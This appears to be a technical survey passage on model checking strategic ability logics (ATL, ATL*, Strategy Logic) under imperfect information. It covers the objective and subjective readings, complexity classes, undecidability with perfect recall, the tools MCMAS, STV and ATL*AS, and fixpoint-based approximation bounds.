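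The opposite translation runs several copies of the game side by side, one for each path in the HyperSL formula. Each strategy depends only on observations of its own copy, and extra formulas ensure that strategies meant to be the same choose the same actions after the same history. The model grows quickly. Two copies of the five-state bank-safe game have 25 states, even before the states record any actions.

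Both translations exclude formulas in which one ability is part of the goal of another. The logics also have no knowledge operator, and they evaluate every formula from one initial state. They can therefore express which strategies an agent can execute, but not whether the agent knows which one wins. One can still express subjective ability by adding a new initial state.

### Knowledge as a special case of ability

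The subjective reading needs no separate knowledge operator. Since φ U φ just means that φ holds now, ⟨⟨a⟩⟩φ U φ is true exactly when φ holds in every state that looks the same to a as the current one, that is, when a knows φ. This formula is plain ATL, so a model checker that supports only subjective ability can also check knowledge. For example, ¬⟨⟨c⟩⟩vote1 U vote1 means that a coercer c does not know that the voter chose candidate 1.

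For a coalition A, the formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ U φ means that every member knows φ if the starting states are those that at least one member cannot distinguish from the actual one. It expresses common knowledge if the starting states are those of the common-knowledge reading. Belardinelli and colleagues (2020) show that the definition of individual knowledge also works with perfect recall. In Constructive Strategic Logic, K_a φ is equivalent to 𝕂_a⟨⟨∅⟩⟩φ U φ, so ordinary knowledge is a special case of constructive knowledge.

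No formula of objective ATL* defines knowledge. To prove this, take two versions of the model in which the lamp is either on forever or off forever, differing only in whether Bob can see the lamp. Nobody has a choice of actions, so uniformity rules out no strategies, and every objective ATL* formula has the same truth value in both versions. But when the lamp is on, "Bob knows that the lamp is on" is true only in the version where he can see it. Belardinelli and colleagues give a different reason in their paper on bisimulations: objective ability does not refer to look-alikes. That is not quite a proof, since look-alikes still determine which strategies are uniform.

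Jamroga's *Knowledge and Strategic Ability for Model Checking* nevertheless gives a translation that replaces knowledge operators with strategic ones. This is consistent with the proof, which only rules out a formula that works in every model without changing the model. A translation for model checking may also change the model, for instance by adding an agent whose moves lead to the look-alike states. In the lamp example, such an agent could move from "on" to "off" only in the version where Bob cannot see the lamp, so a formula about its abilities could be true in one version and false in the other.

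## Computing the answer and what it costs

For memoryless strategies in a finite model, an algorithm can always determine whether a formula of strategic ability is true, because there are only finitely many strategies to try. The amount of computation this takes depends on the goal and on how the modeller describes the model. For single-step goals, it also depends on whether ability is read objectively or subjectively. If two or more agents have perfect recall and see different things, no general algorithm exists.

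### Guess a strategy, then check it

Pilecki, Bednarczyk and Jamroga, in *Synthesis and Verification of Uniform Strategies for Multi-Agent Systems*, consider ATL with uniform memoryless strategies arguably the most appropriate variant for modelling such systems. The standard algorithm for it works from the innermost ability operator outwards:

1. Take a formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩γ whose goal γ contains no other ability operator.
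2. Guess a uniform strategy s for A, which means choosing one action for each observation of each member.
3. Delete every transition in which a member of A departs from s.
4. In the remaining graph, find the set W(s) of states from which γ holds on every path.
5. On the objective reading, mark every state in W(s). On the subjective reading, mark a state only if W(s) contains all its look-alikes.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for the other uniform strategies and keep all the marks. The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩γ is true in exactly the marked states.
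7. Treat the mark as a basic fact and continue with the next operator outwards.

A real program can't guess, so in the worst case it tries the strategies one after another. For the bank safe and the goal F open, there are only two:

| Strategy | W(s) | Objective marks | Subjective marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| type 0 regardless | q1, *open* | q1, *open* | *open* |
| type 1 regardless | q2, *open* | q2, *open* | *open* |
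| All marks | | q1, q2, *open* | *open* |

If a program collected the states in which some strategy wins before comparing look-alikes in step 5, it would compute *de dicto* knowledge and so mark q1 and q2 on the subjective reading as well.

Going through the strategies is the slow part. An agent with 20 different observations and 3 actions at each has 3²⁰ uniform memoryless strategies, about 3.5 billion. A program that checks a million strategies per second needs almost an hour to check them all. If the coalition has a second such agent, there are 3⁴⁰ joint strategies, and the same program needs about 385,000 years.

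The number of strategies only partly explains the difficulty, because agents who see everything have even more of them. Yet Jamroga and colleagues note that with full information, checking an ATL formula takes time at most proportional to the number of transitions times the length of the formula. In that case, an algorithm can choose the best action in each state separately. Uniformity links choices in states that may lie far apart in the game, so a good action in one state may rule out a good action in another.

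### What the complexity classes mean

Complexity theory sorts problems by how the resources needed to solve them grow with the length of the input. Six classes matter here, and each contains the ones before it:

- P: an algorithm can solve the problem in polynomial time.
- NP: every "yes" has a certificate that an algorithm can check in polynomial time.
- Δ₂ᴾ: an algorithm can solve the problem in polynomial time if it may ask questions from NP and get each answer at once.
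- PSPACE: an algorithm can solve the problem with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.
- NEXP: like NP, except that the certificate may be exponentially long and checking it may take exponential time.
- P^NEXP: like Δ₂ᴾ, except that the questions come from NEXP.

A problem is hard for a class if it is at least as difficult as every problem in the class, and complete if it also belongs to the class.

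The table gives the computational complexity for uniform memoryless strategies, as He and colleagues report it. A listed model names every state and transition. A compact model consists of variables and rules that determine the states and transitions. In every row, formulas may contain negation and nested abilities.

| Goals | Listed, objective | Listed, subjective | Compact, objective | Compact, subjective |
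|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step (X only) | P | NP-hard, in Δ₂ᴾ | PSPACE-complete | P^NEXP-complete |
| ATL | Δ₂ᴾ-complete | Δ₂ᴾ-complete | P^NEXP-complete | P^NEXP-complete |
| ATL* | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete | P^NEXP-complete | P^NEXP-complete |

### Listed models

Checking a single ability with a simple goal, such as ⟨⟨A⟩⟩F p, is in NP. The certificate is the strategy, which lists one action per observation, and steps 3 to 5 check it in polynomial time. The subjective reading only adds starting states to the check, at most as many as the model has states.

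Full ATL is harder because its formulas can also contain negated abilities. To check whether the banker can bring about a state in which the robber is unable to open the safe, the algorithm has to establish that no strategy of the robber works, and there is no obvious short certificate for that. It therefore needs a correct yes or no answer for each ability operator and each state. These are polynomially many NP questions, so the problem is in Δ₂ᴾ.

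Knowledge operators do not increase the complexity of model checking. An agent knows φ in a state if φ holds in every state the agent cannot distinguish from it, and the algorithm can check this once it has marked the states where φ holds. Model checking is still Δ₂ᴾ-complete for the logic in *I Would If I Could*, which also has operators that grant actions to agents or revoke them.

For ATL*, checking even one fixed strategy is PSPACE-complete, because the goal can combine temporal operators in arbitrarily complex ways. The problem stays in PSPACE when a program searches through all the strategies, since it can reuse the same memory for each one.

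### Why one-step goals separate the readings

Uniformity does not limit what a coalition can objectively achieve in one step, so the algorithm can try every combination of the members' actions in the actual state. This takes polynomial time when the model is listed explicitly, because the transition table already contains every combination.

On the subjective reading, the members' information sets can overlap so that many of their choices depend on one another. Suppose Ann, Bob and Carla are a team in a quiz about a map. The quizmaster names one country to Ann and one to Bob, either the same country or two neighbours. Ann and Bob each answer "red", "green" or "blue" without hearing the other's country or answer. The team wins if they give the same colour for the same country and different colours for neighbours. Carla hears nothing and can only wait.

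Once the quizmaster has spoken, the objective question is trivial to answer. If both players heard "France", they can both say "red", and if they heard two neighbouring countries, one can say "red" and the other "blue".

The subjective question also takes Carla's uncertainty into account, and she considers every permitted pair of countries possible. The team therefore needs one joint strategy that wins for every such pair. Ann's part of the strategy assigns a colour to each country, and so does Bob's. The pairs with the same country twice force the two assignments to agree, and the pairs of neighbours force neighbouring countries to have different colours. A winning strategy is thus a correct colouring of the map with three colours. Deciding whether a map has such a colouring is NP-complete, so the subjective question is NP-hard.

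On a map of France, Germany, Belgium and Luxembourg, each country borders the other three. The quizmaster can name 16 pairs, and the team has objective ability for every one. But four countries that all border each other need four colours, so none of the team's 6,561 joint strategies wins for all 16 pairs, and the team never has subjective ability.

The hardness depends on Carla, even though she contributes nothing to the play. Suppose only Ann and Bob are on the team and both hear "France". The starting states are the pairs in which at least one of them hears "France". An algorithm can try the nine combinations of Ann's and Bob's colours for France. For each combination, every remaining pair has only one undecided answer, so the algorithm can settle the other countries one at a time. This fits the general result that Jamroga and colleagues cite: checking one-step abilities takes polynomial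 time for coalitions of up to two agents, while for three or more the problem lies between NP and Δ₂ᴾ.

The two-agent bound depends on whose uncertainty is considered. Under common knowledge, Ann and Bob face the full colouring problem even without Carla if the map is connected, because chains of uncertainty then link all the pairs.

### Compact models

Modellers rarely list states by hand, and a compact description with 30 yes-or-no variables can represent more than a billion states. An algorithm that is fast relative to the number of states may therefore be slow relative to the size of the description.

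The complexity of deciding an objective one-step goal rises only to PSPACE, because the coalition still chooses one action per member, and these actions take little space to write down. But even a one-step subjective goal can require an enormous strategy. If the quiz names countries by 30-bit numbers, Ann's strategy is a table of about a billion colours.

He and colleagues show that P^NEXP is enough for all the other cases by running the algorithm above on the full model, which takes exponential time to build. For each ability operator, they ask at each state whether there is a uniform strategy under which no path violates the goal. This question is in NP in the size of the full model. A formula needs only as many rounds of such questions as it has nested layers, and earlier results in complexity theory place such computations in P^NEXP. The only change for the subjective reading is that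 paths from every look-alike of the state must also not violate the goal.

The proof also shows why ATL* is no harder than ATL here. The algorithm translates the goal into an automaton, a simple machine that recognises the paths violating the goal. This automaton can be exponentially larger than the goal, which adds a lot of computation for a listed model. A compact model already expands into an exponentially large full model, so the automaton doesn't change the complexity class.

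To show that the problem is this hard, He and colleagues start from a puzzle about binary numbers. A number x₁x₂…x_w is a solution if there are yes-or-no functions that make a given formula true for all values of some further variables. The task is to decide whether the largest solution ends in 1. One can find the largest solution digit by digit, from left to right. A digit is 1 if some solution begins with the digits found so far followed by a 1. Checking this is a NEXP question, because the certificate may have to contain huge function tables. Each question also depends on the previous answers.

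They turn this puzzle into a game with one stage per digit. An agent represents a function by seeing only its arguments and answering yes or no, so a uniform memoryless strategy for that agent is a table of the function's values. At stage i, the coalition claims values for the earlier digits and proposes a solution in which digit i is 1. An opponent can test the proposal or challenge an earlier digit.

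If the coalition claimed that the challenged digit is 1, it must also win at that earlier stage. If it claimed 0, the formula requires that it be unable to win there. Having to check such inability inside other goals raises the problem's complexity from NEXP to P^NEXP.

In the proof for subjective one-step goals, some of the coalition's members cannot see the further variables. Every combination of their values is then a possible starting state, so the same functions have to work for all combinations. These members have the same effect as Carla in the quiz.

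The result corrects a 2015 paper by Huang, Chen and Su that classified objective ATL and ATL* on compact models as NEXP-complete. He and colleagues found errors in both halves of the proof. For the lower bound, the older paper translated a NEXP-hard problem into a formula of the form ⟨⟨A⟩⟩X p, but this is a one-step goal that needs only PSPACE. For the upper bound, it relied on a computation that alternates many times between "there is" and "for all", whereas NEXP allows only a single "there is".

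The older classification was also doubtful for a general reason. ATL contains negation, so checking that a formula is false is the same as checking that its negation is true. If the problem were NEXP-complete, every "no" answer to a NEXP problem would therefore have the same kind of certificate as a "yes" answer, which most complexity theorists consider unlikely.

Strategy Logic is harder to check on compact models. With knowledge operators and uniform memoryless strategies, model checking is PSPACE-complete on listed models and AEXP(poly)-complete on compact ones. AEXP(poly) is the class of problems solvable in exponential time with polynomially many switches between "there is" and "for all". A verifier who needs only the two ATL operators therefore has a reason to avoid a general Strategy Logic checker, even though Strategy Logic can define both.

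### Why perfect recall can make the problem undecidable

With perfect recall, there are infinitely many strategies, so no program can try them all. Other methods can handle some infinite searches, but for coalitions, no method works in general.

Alur and colleagues announced in 2002 that model checking ATL with imperfect information and perfect recall is undecidable, citing unpublished work by Yannakakis. Dima and Ţiplea (2011) published the first formal proof in *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable*. They turn any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, into a game in which two agents can avoid an error state forever if and only if the machine never halts. No algorithm can decide in general whether a Turing machine halts, so none can decide in general whether the agents have this ability, which is written ⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩G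 ok.

A tape of unlimited length is hard to represent in a game with finitely many states, so Dima and Ţiplea spread the tape over many possible courses of play. In each early round, a third agent either keeps the game on a main track or sends it permanently to a side track. The round in which the game leaves the main track determines which piece of the tape that course of play represents. A separator lies between each pair of neighboring cells.

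While the game is on the main track, agent 1 sees a signal in odd rounds and agent 2 sees a different signal in even rounds. Neither sees the other's signal, and both signals stop when the game leaves the track.

| Piece of tape | Rounds in which agent 1 saw its signal | Rounds in which agent 2 saw its signal |
|---|---|---|
| left border | none | none |
| cell 1 | 1 | none |
| separator 1 | 1 | 2 |
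| cell 2 | 1, 3 | 2 |
| separator 2 | 1, 3 | 2, 4 |

Each row looks the same as the next to one of the two agents. The rows therefore form a chain like the ring of deals in the gambling robots' card game, except that the chain keeps growing.

The chain lets information travel along the tape. Suppose the machine is reading cell 1 and has to move right. In the course of play for cell 1, agent 1 can avoid the error state only by taking an action that means "move right". Agent 1 cannot tell this course from the one for separator 1, so it takes the same action there. In the next round, agent 2 has to repeat the action at separator 1. Agent 2 cannot tell separator 1 from cell 2, so it also takes the action at cell 2, and the machine now reads cell 2. Everywhere else, both agents have to stay idle.

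The whole tape exists only in the strategy, not in any single course of play, so the strategy has to give consistent instructions for every course of play. If the machine runs forever, the agents can follow such a strategy by calculating what the machine does. If the machine halts, the game reaches a point where no action avoids the error.

This proof uses the objective condition, although Dima and Ţiplea call their strategies *de dicto*. They add that the same construction works for *de re* strategies, but it needs a small change under the subjective definition used here. Neither agent can tell the starting state from the error state, because both states lack the two signals, so the subjective test for G ok fails immediately for every machine. If both agents can recognise the starting state, the test starts only there and the proof works. The problem is therefore undecidable under both definitions.

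### Restrictions that restore decidability

The proof needs two agents who each know something that the other does not. A single agent with perfect recall only has to keep track of which states are still possible. In the shooting gallery, the man starts with two possibilities for the duck and has one left after looking. A model with n states has at most 2ⁿ sets of possible states, so an algorithm can solve a larger game whose positions are these sets. Jamroga and colleagues report that the complexity for perfect recall ranges from EXPTIME-complete to undecidable, where EXPTIME is the class of problems solvable in exponential time.

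Strategic ability is also decidable for coalitions that pool all their observations during play, because they act like a single agent. Pooling removes the differences in information that make teams hard to analyse, which is the computational counterpart of the objection that such a team isn't really a team.

A less drastic restriction is hierarchical observation, where the agents can be ranked so that each one sees at least as much as the next. "Decidability results for ATL* with imperfect information and perfect recall" (Berthon, Maubert and Murano, 2018) proves a general theorem that extends decidability results for classes of games, including those with hierarchical observation, to ATL*.

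The tape construction would not work under a hierarchy. If agent 2 could also see agent 1's signal, it could tell every piece of the tape apart. Agent 1 would still confuse each cell with the separator to its right, but nothing would link that separator to the next cell, so information could not travel any further.

Restricting the strategies does not necessarily make model checking decidable. With perfect recall, it remains undecidable even when agents may use only what is common knowledge in their coalition, according to the title of the paper on that variant.

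The simplest way to keep the problem decidable is to limit the agents' memory. A modeller can record the last few observations in the state and then use memoryless strategies, which gives the agents bounded recall. But each additional thing to remember multiplies the number of states and observations, and a negative answer rules out only strategies that need no more memory than the modeller has provided.

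### What MCMAS checks

The model checker MCMAS supports ATL and knowledge operators. Its strategies are memoryless and, by default, do not have to be uniform, which allows an element of "guessing" (Lomuscio, Qu and Raimondi, 2015, *MCMAS*). The user manual, *MCMAS v1.2.2*, describes the default ATL semantics as one with full observability.

In this mode, ⟨⟨r⟩⟩F open is true at q0, the same misleading result as in ATEL. For goals without nested abilities, only a negative result is conclusive, because if the robber could not open the safe even with lucky guesses, he could not open it with a uniform strategy either.

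The option `-uniform` requires uniform strategies. With it, MCMAS considers different versions of the model where each agent always takes the same action when it observes the same thing. By Lomuscio and colleagues' definition, a system satisfies a formula under this option if the formula is true at all initial states in at least one version.

The reading therefore depends on which initial states the user declares. If only q1 is initial, a version in which the robber types 0 is enough, and the answer is the objective "yes". If q1 and q2 are both initial, one version has to work for both, and the answer is the subjective "no".

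Under this definition, a system can satisfy both a formula and its negation. With q1 as the only initial state, ⟨⟨r⟩⟩F open is true in the version where the robber always types 0, and ¬⟨⟨r⟩⟩F open is true in the version where he always types 1. To show that an attacker lacks an ability, a user should therefore check that the formula affirming the ability is false. A result of "true" for the negated formula proves only that the attacker has some strategy that fails.

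Restricting agents outside the coalition to uniform strategies can also change the answer. According to the manual, all agents have uniform strategies under this option unless the user names a group with `-ufgroup`. If the banker is an ordinary agent in the model and the user names no group, one version has the banker always setting the code to 0 and the robber always typing 0. The safe opens in that version, so by the definition ⟨⟨r⟩⟩F open is true even from q0. If the user names a group that contains only the robber, the banker can choose either code, and the answer is correctly "no".

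The manual also describes an option that sets how often MCMAS reports the number of uniform strategies it has processed. The default is every ten, a sign that the tool goes through strategies one after another.

### STV and ATL*AS

*STV+Reductions* (Kurpiewski, Pazderski and colleagues, 2021) adopts the subjective reading with uniform memoryless strategies for the tool STV (Strategic Verifier), so the user doesn't have to declare the states indistinguishable from the initial state as initial states too. STV stores every state and transition explicitly, so it can run out of memory on large models. To avoid trying every strategy, it can approximate the answer with fixpoints or use a search that discards strategies when it finds better ones.

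ATL*AS (Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli, 2025) handles the full language of ATL* with perfect recall by reducing the problem to a parity game, a two-player game on a graph for which good algorithms exist. Its models have no indistinguishability relation. Every agent sees the whole state, so the problem is decidable and the objective and subjective readings coincide. The problem is still hard, since ATL* with perfect recall is complete for 2EXPTIME, the class of problems solvable in doubly exponential time.

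| Tool and mode | Must strategies be uniform? | Memory | Where the strategy has to win |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCMAS, default | no | none | the given state |
| MCMAS, `-uniform` | yes | none | all declared initial states |
| STV | yes | none | the given state and its look-alikes |
| ATL*AS | no, agents see everything | perfect recall | the given state |

For a system with hidden information, ATL*AS can only rule abilities out. If a coalition cannot enforce a goal that contains no nested abilities, even when its members see and remember everything, then it has neither objective nor subjective ability to enforce that goal when information is hidden.

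When a tool's documentation does not make its semantics clear, the bank safe can serve as a test. With q0 as the initial state, ⟨⟨r⟩⟩F open should be false. If the tool returns "true", it allows strategies that are not uniform or fixes the banker's choice in the robber's favour. If it returns "false", ⟨⟨r⟩⟩X⟨⟨r⟩⟩X open can then distinguish the objective reading, on which it is true, from the subjective one, on which it is false. MCMAS also returns "false" for this second formula when only the robber's strategy has to be uniform, but this is because it keeps the same strategy for the inner operator, so the robber can't choose his digit after the banker has set the code.

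## Why the answer cannot be built up one step at a time

With full information, a model checker can find the states from which agent a can eventually reach p without trying strategies one by one. It starts with the states where p already holds, then repeatedly adds every state in which some action of a is sure to lead into the set, until the set stops growing. If the robber could see the code, the checker would start the set for F open with *open*. It would then add q1 and q2, where he types the right digit, and then q0, where he only has to wait. It would never add *jail*.

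The method relies on a law that holds in every model with full information:

⟨⟨a⟩⟩F p ↔ p ∨ ⟨⟨a⟩⟩X⟨⟨a⟩⟩F p

Agent a can eventually reach p if and only if p holds now or a can move to a state from which a can eventually reach p. Logicians call this a fixpoint law, since another round of the method leaves the finished set unchanged. When information is imperfect, its two halves can fail separately:

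- Splitting (left to right): an agent who can reach p, but is not there yet, has a first move after which it still can. If this fails, the method misses states from which the agent can win.
- Combining (right to left): an agent who has a move after which it can reach p can already reach p now. If this fails, the method adds states from which no single strategy wins.

On the subjective reading, p can hold now without agent a having the ability to achieve F p. If the lamp is on forever but Bob cannot see it, he lacks the subjective ability to achieve F on, because for all he knows the lamp is off forever. The p on the right must therefore become K_a p, "a knows that p".

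### Three shooting galleries

Bulling and Jamroga test the law on variants of the shooting gallery. In each, the duck sits in one of two cells, the man has a single shot, and he cannot tell from his firing position which cell the duck is in.

Suppose first that an assistant puts the duck into a cell while the man waits, and that the man cannot look inside. This is the bank-safe game in another form, with the assistant as the banker and the man as the robber. Before the assistant acts, the man can be sure that he will have the objective ability to hit the duck in the next state, but he does not have that ability yet, even with perfect recall. Combining therefore fails on the objective reading with either kind of memory.

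Splitting holds on the objective reading. A uniform strategy that wins from the actual state also wins from every state its first move can lead to.

Combining memoryless strategies can fail objectively even if nobody else acts. In another of Bulling and Jamroga's examples, a husband has to kiss his wife exactly once in the morning. If he does not kiss her at first, she gets angry, and if he kisses her a second time, she gets suspicious. He is too absent-minded to tell whether he has already kissed her, so his strategy must choose the same action before and after the kiss. One kiss gets him to a situation where "never kiss" keeps the peace forever. But from the start, "never kiss" makes her angry and "always kiss" makes her suspicious. The corresponding law for "always" goals, ⟨⟨a⟩⟩G p ↔ p ∧ ⟨⟨a⟩⟩X⟨⟨a⟩⟩G p, therefore also fails from right to left.

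A husband with perfect recall would kiss her only in the first round. Objective combining holds for any agent that has perfect recall and acts alone, because each of its strategies then has a single outcome path. Contrary to Bulling and Jamroga's remark, the law for F can fail in single-agent models when strategies are memoryless. For example, if the morning ends after two rounds, combining fails for the absent-minded husband on the F goal "eventually the morning ends in peace".

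For the subjective reading, suppose the man can look into the cells and then return to his firing position, without an assistant. Looking takes him to a state where he sees the duck, say on the left. There he knows that "shoot left regardless" will win, so he has a move after which he has the subjective ability to hit the duck. Without memory he lacks this ability at the start, because a blind shot may miss, and if he plans to look first he never shoots.

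With perfect recall, the man can combine the two plans. Any single agent with perfect recall can do the same under the subjective definition of ability. For each observation the agent might make after the first move, some plan wins from every state with that observation, so one strategy can contain all these plans without conflict.

Splitting fails, however, in the third gallery, where the cells are open at the start and close before the man can shoot. While they are open he sees the duck on the left, so he has the subjective ability to hit it by following "shoot left regardless". One step later the cells are shut, and he cannot tell this state from one with the duck on the right. Subjective ability now requires a shot that wins from both positions, and there is none. He therefore loses the ability while following a plan that will succeed. This happens even with perfect recall, because the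 definition tests an ability inside another formula using only the current observation.

| Information and reading | Memory | Splitting | Combining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full information | either | holds | holds |
| Objective | none | holds | fails |
| Objective | perfect recall | holds | fails |
| Subjective | none | fails | fails |
| Subjective | perfect recall | fails | holds for one agent |

The last entry does not extend to teams under the usual convention, which takes every member's uncertainty into account. *Approximate Verification of Strategic Abilities under Imperfect Information* (Jamroga, Knapik and colleagues, 2019) gives a counterexample, retold here with four rooms. Ann and Bob enter a room they did not choose, and each presses a red or a green button. In room 1 both must press red, in room 4 both must press green, and in rooms 2 and 3 they need only press the same colour.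 Ann cannot tell room 1 from room 2, or room 3 from room 4, while Bob cannot tell room 2 from room 3.

In every room the pair has the subjective ability to win. In rooms 1 and 2, neither player considers room 4 possible, so "always red" works. In rooms 3 and 4, "always green" works. But before they enter, no single plan wins in all four rooms. Ann must press red in room 1, so she also presses red in room 2. Bob must match her there, so he also presses red in room 3. Ann must match him in room 3, so she also presses red in room 4, where they lose. Remembering the past would not help, because nothing has happened yet that would let them tell the rooms apart.

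### Laws that hold on one reading only

Splitting is a general law, or valid formula, of objective ability but not of subjective ability. For the opposite case, Bulling and Jamroga use a formula about two agents. Let ψ stand for ⟨⟨c⟩⟩X⟨⟨a⟩⟩X p, which means that c can make sure that a will then be able to bring about p in one step. The formula is:

⟨⟨a⟩⟩ψ U ψ → ⟨⟨a, c⟩⟩F p

On the subjective reading, the part before the arrow means that a knows ψ. It follows that a and c together know how to reach p, because c has a suitable action for each of its observations in the possible starting states, and a has one for each of its observations one step later. Since c's choices matter only in the first step and a's only in the second, their choices never conflict, and even memoryless agents can carry out the plan.

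On the objective reading, the premise means only that ψ is true now. A counterexample adds a bystander c, who can only wait, to the gallery where the assistant hides the duck. After the bystander waits one step, the man will be objectively able to hit the duck, so the premise is true at the start. The conclusion is false, because the man and the bystander have no uniform strategy that wins for both of the assistant's choices. Bulling and Jamroga conclude that neither set of laws contains the other, whichever kind of memory one assumes for each.

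This is consistent with the fact that subjective ability implies objective ability. Because of that implication, every law of subjective ability would also be a law of objective ability if the laws all had the form ⟨⟨A⟩⟩γ. But almost no formula of that form is valid, since for any goal that is not true on every path, there is a game in which the coalition cannot achieve it. Likewise, a denial of ability, ¬⟨⟨A⟩⟩γ, is valid only if γ is impossible.

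Nontrivial laws connect one ability to another, usually as an implication. Abilities hold less often under the subjective reading than under the objective one, so both the premise and the conclusion are true less often. The change in the premise makes the law easier to satisfy, and the change in the conclusion makes it harder. The net effect depends on the formula. In splitting, the effect on the conclusion is larger, because the conclusion requires a subjective ability after the cells have closed.

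The other comparisons come out more neatly. Every law for games with hidden information, on either reading, is also a law for games with full information, because full information is a special case. Every law for memoryless agents is also a law for agents with perfect recall. The converses fail. For example, if something need not go wrong, then all agents together can keep it from going wrong:

¬⟨⟨∅⟩⟩F ¬p → ⟨⟨all⟩⟩G p

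This is a law of objective ability with perfect recall, since the agents can follow any path that avoids trouble. It fails for agents without memory. In the example of the absent-minded husband, a peaceful course of events exists, but none of his strategies produces it.

With full information, memory makes a difference to the laws of ATL* but not to those of plain ATL. Suppose a robot can leave its base to clean or to deliver a parcel, and returns to base after either task. After cleaning, it is still able to deliver, but a memoryless robot has no single strategy for doing both because it always chooses the same task at its base.

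A verifier that rewrites a specification using a textbook equivalence can change its meaning. Replacing ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F p with p ∨ ⟨⟨a⟩⟩X⟨⟨a⟩⟩F p makes the property weaker on the objective reading. On the subjective reading, either formula can be true where the other is false.

### Strategies that an agent can work out afresh

*Alternating Epistemic Mu-Calculus* (Bulling and Jamroga, 2011) keeps the stepwise method and defines a logic for studying what it computes when information is imperfect. The logic has an operator ⟨A⟩φ for subjective ability to bring about φ in one step, knowledge operators, and two operators for repetition, μ and ν. The formula μZ(…Z…) stands for the smallest set of states Z that the expression in brackets leaves unchanged. To find it, one starts with the empty set and applies the expression repeatedly until the set stops changing. The formula νZ(…Z…) stands for the largest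 such set, which one finds by starting with all states and removing some in each round until the set stops changing.

The stepwise method for "eventually p" is μZ(p ∨ ⟨a⟩Z). Its first round gives the states where p holds, and each later round adds the states in which agent a knows an action that leads into the set built so far.

Their example is a man drinking with friends in a pub. When he finishes drinking he will go home to his wife, but by then he will be so confused that he cannot rule out that she has left him. He has no choices to make, and she is in fact at home, so the ATL formula for "he can get back to his wife" is true in the pub on either reading. The fixpoint formula is false there. Its set starts with the state in which he is at home with her, and it cannot grow to include the state before that, because he cannot tell that earlier state from one that leads to an empty house.

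The fixpoint thus describes a more demanding ability, in which the agent can work out a winning continuation at every step from its current observation. Bulling and Jamroga call such strategies recomputable. ATL, by contrast, assumes that agents remember which strategy they are following even if they forget everything else. Writing K_a p instead of p in the formula adds the requirement that the agent will know when it has reached its goal.

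No better translation can remove the difference. In a second version of the story, the wife has left, but the man cannot rule out that she is at home. The ATL formula is true in the pub in one version and false in the other, while every formula of the new logic without alternating μ and ν has the same truth value there in both. Some formulas of this logic also have no counterpart in ATL.

The fixpoint is easier to compute because each round only involves choosing actions for the next step. For coalitions of one or two agents, the whole computation takes polynomial time.

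### A lower and an upper bound

Jamroga and colleagues turn the fixpoint into a method for checking subjective ability with memoryless strategies. They compute a lower bound and an upper bound. The ability exists if the lower bound is true and does not exist if the upper bound is false. If the lower bound is false and the upper bound is true, the question stays open.

The plain formula μZ(p ∨ ⟨a⟩Z) is neither a lower nor an upper bound. It is true for Bob next to the burning lamp, who lacks the ability, and false for the man in the pub, who has it. An earlier paper, *Approximating Strategic Abilities under Imperfect Information* (2015), reports experiments with plain translations of this kind. They were much faster to check than the ATL formulas, but their answers did not correlate with the correct ones.

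Three repairs lead to a reliable lower bound:

- Starting from K_a p instead of p takes care of Bob. For a single agent this is already enough. Each round settles whole information sets, and since these do not overlap, a later round never has to change an earlier choice.
- For a team, the sets of states that at least one member confuses do overlap, which is what defeats Ann and Bob. The one-step test therefore has to cover everything that the team's common knowledge leaves open. These larger blocks do not overlap.
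- The team may take several steps inside a block before it reaches the target, as long as a single uniform strategy gets it there from every state in the block. Jamroga and colleagues call this the "steadfast" next step and write it ⟨A⟩•.

The third repair matters when an agent does not notice every move. Suppose robot 2 has broken down and can only wait, while robot 1 must push the carriage to position 1. Robot 1 cannot tell positions 0 and 2 apart. One push takes the carriage from 0 to 1, but from 2 it first goes to 0. An ordinary next step would have to reach position 1 from both positions with a single push, so the computation would stop with the answer "no". With the steadfast step, robot 1 keeps pushing until the floor changes colour.

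If E_A means that every member of A knows something and C_A that it is common knowledge in A, the bounds are:

| Goal | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| F p | μZ(E_A p ∨ ⟨A⟩•Z) | E_A⟨⟨A⟩⟩F p, with full information |
| G p | νZ(C_A p ∧ ⟨A⟩•Z) | E_A⟨⟨A⟩⟩G p, with full information |

For G p, the steadfast step must last at least one round. The published definition omits this requirement, but if the step could last zero rounds, the lower bound would be true wherever p is common knowledge now, even if p is about to become false.

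The upper bound holds when every member knows that the coalition could win with perfect information. For negated formulas, the two bounds switch roles.

At q1, the upper bound is true because the robber could open the safe if he saw the code, and the lower bound is false because no digit works for both codes. The bounds therefore leave the question open, although the correct answer is "no". The method can answer "no" only if, in some state the coalition considers possible, it would lose even with full information. So it cannot confirm that a secret keeps an attacker out when knowing the secret would let him in.

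The lower bound can also be false when the coalition does have a winning strategy. Two working robots know how to bring the carriage to position 1, but robot 2 never knows that it is there, because it cannot tell position 1 from position 0. E_A pos1 is therefore false everywhere, so the lower bound has no state to start from. More generally, the lower bound can be true only if the coalition has a strategy that it can work out again along the way. This excludes TianJi and Castles, whose players forget their own earlier moves.

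### How often the bounds agree

Jamroga and colleagues compared the bounds with exact checking by MCMAS. In their voting model, each voter picks a candidate and may give a coercer proof of the choice. The coercer then decides whether to punish the voter. The property in the table, which is true, is that the coercer can ensure that any voter who finishes unpunished has voted for candidate 1.

In the bridge model, the declarer has to win more than half of the remaining tricks. She sees her own cards and the dummy's, and remembers the cards already played. Most results are averages over 20 random deals per size. In a harder variant, an absent-minded declarer does not see the cards on the table until the end of each trick.

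| Model | States | Lower bound | Upper bound | Bounds agree | MCMAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting, 2 voters | 225 | 0.002 s | 0.001 s | 100% | 15 s |
| Voting, 4 voters | 50,625 | 23 s | 0.8 s | 100% | over 48 h |
| Bridge, 2 cards each | 310 | 0.002 s | 0.001 s | 100% | 2.4 h |
| Bridge, 4 cards each | 534,722 | 172 s | 2.6 s | 100% | over 48 h |
| Bridge, 5 cards each (one deal) | 2,443,467 | 76 h | 32 min | 100% | over 48 h |
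| Absent-minded, 1 card each | 19 | under 0.001 s | under 0.001 s | 100% | 15 h |
| Absent-minded, 2 cards each | 774 | 0.01 s | 0.02 s | 90% | over 48 h |
| Absent-minded, 3 cards each | 51,865 | 29 s | 2.5 s | 80% | over 48 h |

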